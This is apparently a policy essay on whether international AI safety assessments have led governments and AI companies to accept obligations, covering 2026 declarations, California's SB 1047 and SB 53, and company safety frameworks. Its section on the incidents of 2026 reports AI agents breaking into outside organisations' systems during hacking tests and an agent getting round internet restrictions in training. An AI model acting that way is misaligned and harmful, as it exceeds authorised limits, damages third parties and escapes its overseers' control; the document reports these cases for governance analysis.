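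Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed at the launch, according to the Canadian announcement summarised in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Japan took part in the meeting, so Global News may have mistaken it for a signatory, or Japan may have signed shortly afterwards. Two weeks later, HeadTopics reported 17 states and ten developers, while Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. Both counts could be right if another country and company joined in between, or if one country supplied two leaders, as Finland did in September.

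The US Treasury secretary attended, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China signed at the launch. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The promises described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) are more specific than those in the summit declarations. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and they plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

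Governments have therefore accepted at least a public commitment. An outsider could check in a year whether the repository exists and whether any signatory has changed its liability law. But the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators following up.

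It is harder to say how much the expert reports influenced the call. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control, which are close to the safety report's main concerns. But governments had already listed most of these dangers at Bletchley and Seoul. The call's emphasis on independent evaluation matches the expert reports more closely, because the UN panel had complained that developers design most of the tests of their own systems.

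Bengio took part in the meeting, and LawZero, a research organisation he founded, signed the call. His influence could have come through the discussions rather than the reports. ABC Color describes the meeting as a continuation of contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. Those contacts began two weeks before the UN panel published anything, so its report did not start the process, though it may have affected what the participants agreed. The February safety report was already available when the contacts began.

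### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At its close, Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung reports that he wants it within a year, and The Brussels Times also gives next year as the target.

The framework would cover safety tests, standards and transparency. It would include independent checks on advanced models and reporting of serious incidents across borders. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, and to be able to test AI in their local conditions. He did not ask for identical rules everywhere. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

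The Bridgetown meeting produced a call to negotiate a voluntary framework. The hosts issued the call themselves, and it is not yet clear which governments will support it. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. They expected an American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of pledges from either country. Guterres wants about US$3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help poorer countries build up AI skills and equipment, but the declaration names no donors.

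One request at the summit, Guterres's call for local testing, has a fairly direct link to a report. A thematic paper from the UN panel stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. An English test showing that a model refuses dangerous requests may be weak evidence of how it behaves in Haitian Creole. Guterres's request fits this finding well, although he had other reasons to want help for countries that lack AI expertise.

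Two speakers suggested ways to enforce the promises. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to buy AI systems only if it has the right to switch them off, and thought that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Macron's proposal resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, and it could apply to companies whose own governments refuse to join. Barbados alone is too small a market to impose much on a large developer, but many small countries might be able to if they all set the same purchase condition.

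The next table compares what governments have supported so far. "No" means that a government was not among the signatories at the launch.

| Step | Support | United States | China | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | A plan to propose risk thresholds |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | 58 countries at first | No | Yes | General principles |
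| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 to 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary principles |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | No obligations to sign | – | – | Discussion |
| Norwegian–Finnish call, September 2026 | 20 states and the Commission, later 32 states | No | No | Requests to companies, governments and the UN |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 states, later 17 or 18 | No | No | Specific promises without penalties |
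| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | Issued by the hosts | No known pledge | No known pledge | A request to negotiate a framework |

### Can the United States and China cooperate without a shared report?

The New Delhi text is the only one of these that both the United States and China endorsed. The two countries have also begun to deal with each other directly on AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

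The two governments started talking without agreeing on a name for the subject or on a report about it. Governments need to agree on very little of the science to set up an incident channel. If an AI agent running in one country attacks a power company in the other, both governments want to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Both benefit from being able to ask, whatever they think about the long-term dangers of AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963 for much the same reason, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them.

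This counts against the idea that governments need a shared assessment before they can cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence about more demanding obligations. A hotline requires almost nothing of either side and does not stop them from building what they had planned. A limit on training or releasing models would be a much deeper commitment, and each government would want to know where the danger begins and whether the other was keeping to the limit. A joint assessment could help them judge where the danger begins, but they would still need a way to verify compliance.

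Cooperation between the two countries could also make the wider process less important. If they settle their main concerns privately, Kenya and Barbados will have little say in the result, even though the risks can affect them. But a bilateral agreement could equally give the UN something to build on, since almost any global rule on frontier models would need the support of both.

### Is agreement growing, or does signing cost nothing?

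One interpretation is that the reports are building an agreement that has yet to become rules. The ozone negotiations followed that course, with states at first promising only to cooperate and then agreeing to binding limits two years later. The AI texts have become more specific since New Delhi, and the lists of signatories have grown within weeks. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. He thinks the analysis is already good and that action has to catch up.

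The other interpretation is that governments endorse expert findings because doing so commits them to nothing. The voluntary New Delhi principles drew the broadest support, while the specific promises of the Paris Call have attracted only 17 or 18 governments. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Paris Call had been open for only two weeks. The missing thresholds are stronger evidence, because governments set themselves a deadline and let it pass. Canada's behaviour also fits this interpretation. It signed both of the autumn calls, but when reporters asked in September whether it was leading international efforts, its AI minister cited proposed rules on chatbots and C$150 million for Bengio's research.

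The United States often refuses to sign, though, which would be odd if signing had no consequences. American officials seem to think that a non-binding text can lead to something they would dislike, much as the governments that refused to welcome the IPCC's 1.5°C report did.

Up to the summer of 2026, the record fits the sceptical interpretation better. The autumn is harder to interpret, because some governments became more willing to make specific promises. The AI incidents explain the timing of this change better than the reports do, since the safety report had already been out for months and the Norwegian–Finnish call cited the incidents. The reports may have helped leaders understand more quickly what the incidents meant. Cabinet papers or interviews could show whether they did, but the public texts cannot.

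The two interpretations lead to different expectations for the year to November 2027.

| What to watch | If agreement is building | If signing costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Second Global Dialogue, May 2027 | Governments agree on specific priorities, such as what counts as a serious incident | Governments repeat general principles |
| Guterres's framework | A text with thresholds or definitions taken from the expert reports | More talks, or a list of voluntary options |
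| Paris Call | The repository holds comparable test results, and some signatories change their liability laws | More signatories, but few results and no new laws |
| Macron's market-access condition | Several signatories write it into law or purchasing rules | Signatories avoid the subject |

More meetings would fit either interpretation. Norway has made frontier AI safety its priority for 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain plans to give AI a leading place in its G20 presidency the same year. Both countries' terms will almost certainly produce statements.

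The market-access condition would be the most informative test, because a signatory government that enforced it might lose access to a popular American or Chinese model, or face retaliation from the country where the developer is based. A voluntary framework by November 2027 seems quite likely, since states can support one without changing much. A binding international duty by then seems very unlikely, unless another serious incident changes the American or Chinese position.

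## Have AI companies accepted obligations based on expert reports?

Most of the joint texts require more of AI companies than of the governments that sign them, and some companies have signed the Paris Call as well. The closest thing to a before-and-after test of how companies respond to expert advice comes from California, where many frontier developers are headquartered. In 2024 the state legislature passed an AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025, three months after they published their report, he signed a weaker bill that the large developers resisted much less.

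### Two California bills

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In August 2024 Wiener cut the bill back on the industry's advice. He dropped a proposed state AI division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante's legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

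In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

A year later he signed the second bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A briefing by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls the vetoed bill a stricter version of the new law. The main differences are as follows.

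| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to switch the model off | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
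| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. SB 1047's higher fines would have applied only where a violation had caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

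The leading developers set out their positions in letters and public statements.

| Company | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it before the final vote |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and said that the federal government should make such rules | Asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements, then welcomed the signed law |
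| Meta | Opposed it | Called the signed law a positive step |
| Google | Opposed it | Gave no public endorsement |

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported SB 1047, so the industry was never united. But OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all softened their positions between the two bills, though Anthropic had already been the least hostile of the four to SB 1047.

### What SB 53 took from the experts

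The group that Newsom convened published its final report in June 2025. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft, but one of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill. Companies would therefore have found it hard to dismiss the report as the work of the bill's supporters.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that outsiders check those claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. It summarised this approach as "trust but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill.

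Their report said it would "build directly upon" the first *International AI Safety Report* for its account of what AI can do and how it could cause harm. They adopted its three categories of risk and its list of harms that already have clear evidence. They also used its "evidence dilemma" to argue that if governments have to act before the evidence is complete, an early law should make companies produce more evidence. This is the clearest case so far of a finding from an international AI report contributing to the reasoning behind a law.

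The rest of the report depends less on the international assessment. Bommasani and colleagues took much of their evidence about recent progress from companies' own test reports. Anthropic, for instance, added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The recommendations rely heavily on historical examples, including tobacco companies' concealment of the dangers of smoking and the weak security of the early internet.

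Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), another law firm's briefing, says that SB 53 adopts key elements of the expert report. The law's opening findings repeat several of the report's principles in similar words. Bommasani and colleagues suggested combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too. They also wanted regulators to be able to revise thresholds as the technology changes, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

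SB 1047 already contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the experts' report did not introduce those ideas. It may have had more effect on which parts of SB 1047 survived, because it gave legislators a reasoned case for disclosure and incident reporting but no comparable case for compulsory shutdown or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

Legislators also left out some of the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues thought disclosure was not enough without independent checks, and proposed legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. SB 53 has no such protection. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

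### Did companies accept SB 53 because it required less?

The simplest explanation for the companies' milder reaction is that SB 53 would burden them less. Anthropic's endorsement supports this. The company praised the expert group's approach, but it also welcomed that the bill required disclosure instead of the earlier bill's technical measures, and said SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers already did. By then most leading developers had published safety frameworks, and several had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires similar documents.

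SB 53 requires AI companies to do more than they were already doing, though much less than a ban on releasing dangerous models would. No state law had previously required companies to report serious AI incidents, or to send the state summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. A company that has published a framework also now risks a fine if it ignores it.

The scope of the law also favours this explanation. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The experts had advised against general thresholds based on company size, since small developers can build influential models. Neither Newsom's stated objection nor the experts' advice explains the scope of SB 53, and the biggest change between the two bills was in the burden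 on companies.

The expert report probably did more to change what Newsom would sign than what companies would accept. He had asked for a scientific basis, and the report gave him one for a modest law. This could also have helped the companies, because a compromise from respected academics is easier to accept in public than one from a political opponent. But to show that the report made companies more willing to accept a real burden, we would need to find a company that opposed a duty before June 2025 and accepted the same duty afterwards. The removal of the audits suggests that this did not happen with the experts' most demanding advice.

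### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies had accepted a broader set of promises before either bill became law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China.

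Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to cover the following points.

1. How the company assesses the risks of its models, including before release.
2. The thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
3. How the company will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. What it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company promised not to develop or release the model at all.

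The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for safety and to be open about how they carried out the commitments. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

The commitments name no expert report, and the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had appeared only days earlier. They therefore show little about whether companies act on expert findings. They are still valuable evidence because they are old enough for outsiders to check what the companies did, while most other AI promises are too recent or too vague to check.

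METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a public list of the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 signatories by December 2025, including four that joined after the summit. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names those that had not.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
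|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| The four that joined later | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The two in the middle column are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The six that had published nothing were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). Publication is the easiest part of the commitment to check, and 60 per cent of the companies had complied with it about ten months after the deadline.

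Some of the companies would have complied anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, within days of the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. Six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight independently, so the commitment very probably brought their publication forward, and it may have been the only reason some of them published at all. A voluntary promise with a public deadline can therefore change what companies do, at least when keeping it requires little more than writing a document.

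### What the frameworks contain

The documents are much weaker than their number suggests. The campaign group The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic in a February 2025 press release. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reproduces the release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the 12 published frameworks in more detail for SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have raised their scores considerably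 by adopting practices already in one another's frameworks.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul commitments did not require the standards of a nuclear power station. Stelling and colleagues also assessed what the companies wrote, and their conduct might be better or worse than their documents suggest. But several of the findings relate directly to the Seoul text.

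The companies had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The companies had also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not contain, but most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like a pause. Although the companies had promised to explain any changes, Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification.

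Responsibility inside the companies was often just as vague. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

SB 53 could make companies' safety frameworks even vaguer. The law lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to pause after a specific test result than a promise to "consider appropriate measures", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer promise unless regulators insist on more precise frameworks.

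An earlier set of promises has a similar record. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments at the Biden administration's request. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on their public conduct. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments, each scored at least 66 per cent. The other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. Membership of the forum may have helped, but its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and more public attention. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, perhaps because the keenest companies signed first.

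Companies can also withdraw a promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists a new version of Anthropic's framework in February 2026 and several further revisions that spring. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the February version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic, which had scored highest in the SaferAI review, thus weakened the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep.

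### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

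Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more work in September because an agent had got round internet restrictions during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

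In these accounts, the companies held back because of their own incidents and test results, not because of an international report. The timing supports this. The February safety report had already warned that pre-release tests were becoming less reliable, and reviewers from both companies had read drafts of it. Yet the companies announced these pauses only after their agents had broken into real systems. The report may have helped some staff argue for caution, but it was not enough by itself.

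Some developers also became more willing to accept regulation. On 9 September OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had already argued in 2024 that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier AI, so this was a smaller change than it looks. A national law could also free the company from following different rules in each state.

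Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that the industry coordinate how fast it advances. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think the whole industry needed to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If an expert finding had persuaded the industry, its leaders would probably have agreed more closely about what followed from it.

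### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

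On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 on outside audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required them, in 2024, and legislators removed them from SB 53 before he signed it in 2025. In 2026 six companies voluntarily promised outside audits, including three that had opposed SB 1047. The promise could require real changes, because few of the frameworks in the SaferAI review described independent oversight inside the company. But under SB 1047 a company would have had to hire an auditor every year and publish an edited version of the findings, and the state could have sued a company that didn't comply. A company that signed the accord can choose a lenient auditor, or stop using one, without breaking any law.

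The international reports probably did little to bring about the accord, since the same American administration had declined to back the safety report and voted against the UN panel's members. The companies had other reasons to sign. The Senate was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun to examine several developers, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). A voluntary accord can be both a sincere response to an accident and a way to discourage Congress from passing a stricter law.

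The accord's value as evidence will depend on what the companies do next. The Seoul record suggests that most of the six will appoint an auditor and announce the appointment, because doing so is visible and fairly cheap. It gives less reason to expect them to let the auditor delay a profitable model.

### What developers know that outsiders do not

Chemical companies in the 1980s knew how much CFC they produced but depended on outside scientists to learn what was happening to the ozone layer, which is one reason a scientific panel could tell DuPont something new. AI developers are in a different position because they test their models before anyone else can use them. Bommasani and colleagues write that these companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. In a 2024 index they cite, large developers scored an average of only 31 per cent for openness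 about how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for openness about the effects of their models once people use them.

A developer can still use an expert report to learn about other companies' models, or about harms that appear only when millions of people use AI. But the question that matters most to a developer is whether its next model is safe to release, and outside experts usually know less about that than the developer does and find out later.

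This should make an assessment less persuasive to AI companies than the ozone reports were to chemical firms. Companies also may not act on what they know. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that emphasized the uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately, but the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. In the tobacco case, outside research mattered because it reached doctors, legislators and courts, and litigation eventually led to a settlement worth over $200 billion in its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues stress that AI companies may have different motives, and many have published warnings about their own products. Still, the comparison shows that a report can lead to obligations even if the companies learn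 nothing from it, as long as it informs the people who can impose rules on them, as happened on a modest scale with SB 53.

Developers also know less about their own systems than they might think. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for unidentified risks. They tended to test for a fixed list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer that tests only for listed dangers has little advantage over outsiders in noticing others, so an independent assessment is more likely to tell it something new about those.

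## Would a different design make the AI reports a better basis for obligations?

California's SB 53 drew some of its reasoning from an international AI report, but no government or company is known to have accepted a demanding duty mainly because of such a report. Researchers have proposed several changes to how experts produce these reports. Most would make the reports more credible or legitimate, while fewer would connect their findings to a rule, though the history of ozone regulation suggests that this connection matters at least as much.

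### One report for governments and another for speed

The most developed proposal is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which dates from August 2024, before the UN panel existed. It drew on a July workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued that no single report could satisfy everybody, because including more governments makes a report slower and covering more topics makes it less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research also keeps out the newest data, much of which companies hold.

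They therefore proposed two reports. For one, governments and scientists would work together at the UN for several years on a broad report about AI's risks and benefits, much as they do at the IPCC. Government involvement would give the report more legitimacy, and officials who had worked on it would enter negotiations already knowing the subject and each other. However, the process would be slow, and the scientists would lose some independence.

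Meanwhile, independent academics would write a report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse the questions but would have no say over the answers. This should keep the report credible and up to date, and the UN could formally request it as a source for its own work. Pouget and colleagues point out that an outside report can influence the UN even without such a request. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned, did so after 2006.

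One argument for keeping governments out is that research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner than climate science. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered a "Commission on Frontier AI" and called for a clear buffer between its experts and officials. Governments nominate experts to the IPCC, but climate science is established enough to limit what a politically motivated expert can plausibly claim. Nominees to an AI commission would have more room to push their government's view. The paper concluded that a broadly representative commission might fail to build a consensus, and that smaller panels with less official authority might cope better with the pace of change.

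Governments mostly chose to keep the reports independent, so both existing AI reports resemble the fast report in the Carnegie–Oxford plan, and nobody is writing the slow one. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a report led by scientists at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. They look partly right about dilution, since the UN panel's first report covers a wide range of subjects briefly. Its legitimacy is harder to judge, because the General Assembly approved the panel's members but governments have not endorsed its findings.

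Adding the missing report would probably do little for rules on frontier models. Oweke notes that even the UN's biodiversity panel, which works faster than the IPCC, takes about three years per assessment. At that pace, an AI report that governments began now would come out in late 2029. It could still be useful on subjects that change more slowly than frontier models, such as unequal access to computing power, and developing countries asked for more influence over the panel. But the United States left the IPCC after three decades of approving its summaries, so a government's approval of an AI report is unlikely to bind a later administration.

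### A council that can amend the text

The Oxford initiative's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) is meant to involve governments without giving each of them a veto. It calls for a committee of 15 to 20 experts and a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The experts would write a report each year, and the council could change the wording only by a two-thirds vote, or 27 states if all 40 voted. A state that disagreed could add a footnote saying so.

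Suppose the experts write that developers' own tests "cannot reliably show" whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and some governments want to change this to "may not always show". The next table shows what might happen with the same 40 governments under three sets of rules.

| Governments that want the weaker wording | Consensus, as at the IPCC | Oxford scheme | Experts alone |
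|---|---|---|---|
| None | The sentence stays, and all 40 have approved it | It stays, with the council's approval | It stays, and no government has taken a position |
| 1 | Governments weaken or drop it | It stays, with one footnote | It stays |
| 20 | Governments weaken or drop it | It stays, with up to 20 footnotes | It stays |
| 27 | Governments weaken or drop it | The council adopts the weaker wording | It stays |

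The Oxford scheme protects the experts well against a lone objector, the case that causes the IPCC most trouble, but less well against a large coalition. IPCC authors can refuse a change that their chapters don't support, whereas the Oxford scheme would let 27 governments overrule the experts. A council could therefore put a claim into the report that its authors believed to be false, and readers who knew this would have less reason to trust the rest.

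A smaller group of governments would also have some power, because the council has to approve the finished report, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Fourteen governments could not change the text themselves, but they could block the report unless the experts agreed to change a sentence. Morse and colleagues would have working groups publish their own drafts earlier in the year, so a blocked report would not keep all the findings from the public.

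The footnotes may be the most useful part for anyone negotiating a rule. If a government with large AI developers formally disputes the sentence on testing, other countries learn early that it will probably resist a treaty on testing, and on what grounds. A government that adds no footnote tacitly accepts the finding, which is a weak commitment but more than it makes now. But footnotes are easy to add, so governments could attach one to every inconvenient finding and make the science look more disputed than it is.

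The scheme also depends on who sits on the council. Morse and colleagues say that excluding the leading AI countries would seriously damage the panel, but the United States voted against appointing the current panel and might well refuse a seat.

The UN panel could adopt part of the idea without asking governments, because it writes its own procedures. It could let members record dissents, as advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* can, and publish short replies from any government that sends one. This would take very little effort and would answer one of the strongest criticisms of the first report, that readers cannot see where the panel's members disagreed.

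### Who should convene the experts

Governments set up both of the current reports. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers should also organise themselves through NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani, the first author of California's expert report, thinks that the safety report is the best available summary of the evidence, but that researchers lack a process for agreeing on what the evidence means.

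He suggests some cheap trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions all year and present its conclusions at the conference. NeurIPS could invite papers that survey researchers' opinions or explain why studies conflict. It could also hold debates and poll researchers before and after the conference.

Polls would add to credibility in a way that neither current report does. A minister might learn that 80 per cent of testing specialists trust a particular test and 20 per cent do not. Bommasani also calls the process legitimate, but he means that the participants are experts and that any scientist can easily join, which is narrower than the meaning used in the assessment literature. A government that thinks foreign experts have ignored its concerns would gain nothing from a vote among conference delegates.

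The conference's main drawback is its ties to industry. Bommasani acknowledges that companies supply many of its attendees, much of its money and some of its leaders. He would handle this much as NeurIPS handles conflicts of interest when it reviews papers. But those rules work because an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, and replacing a large part of a profession is much harder. By 2022 over 70 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into industry and fewer than 20 per cent stayed in universities, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

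Bommasani expects objections that policy is not the conference's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people who differ about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. His reply seems right for questions about measurement. He also concedes that seeking consensus can leave out extreme outcomes, because experts agree least about those. This is a more serious problem for safety rules, which often concern such outcomes.

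Changing the host of a yearly report on advanced AI would replace one weakness with another. Pouget and colleagues compared other possible hosts. Government AI safety institutes know the technology but belong mainly to rich, friendly countries. The OECD has experience producing yearly technical reports, but its 38 members are also mostly rich, and China could not easily join as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, is more independent and inclusive, but its funding often comes project by project.

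### Narrower questions

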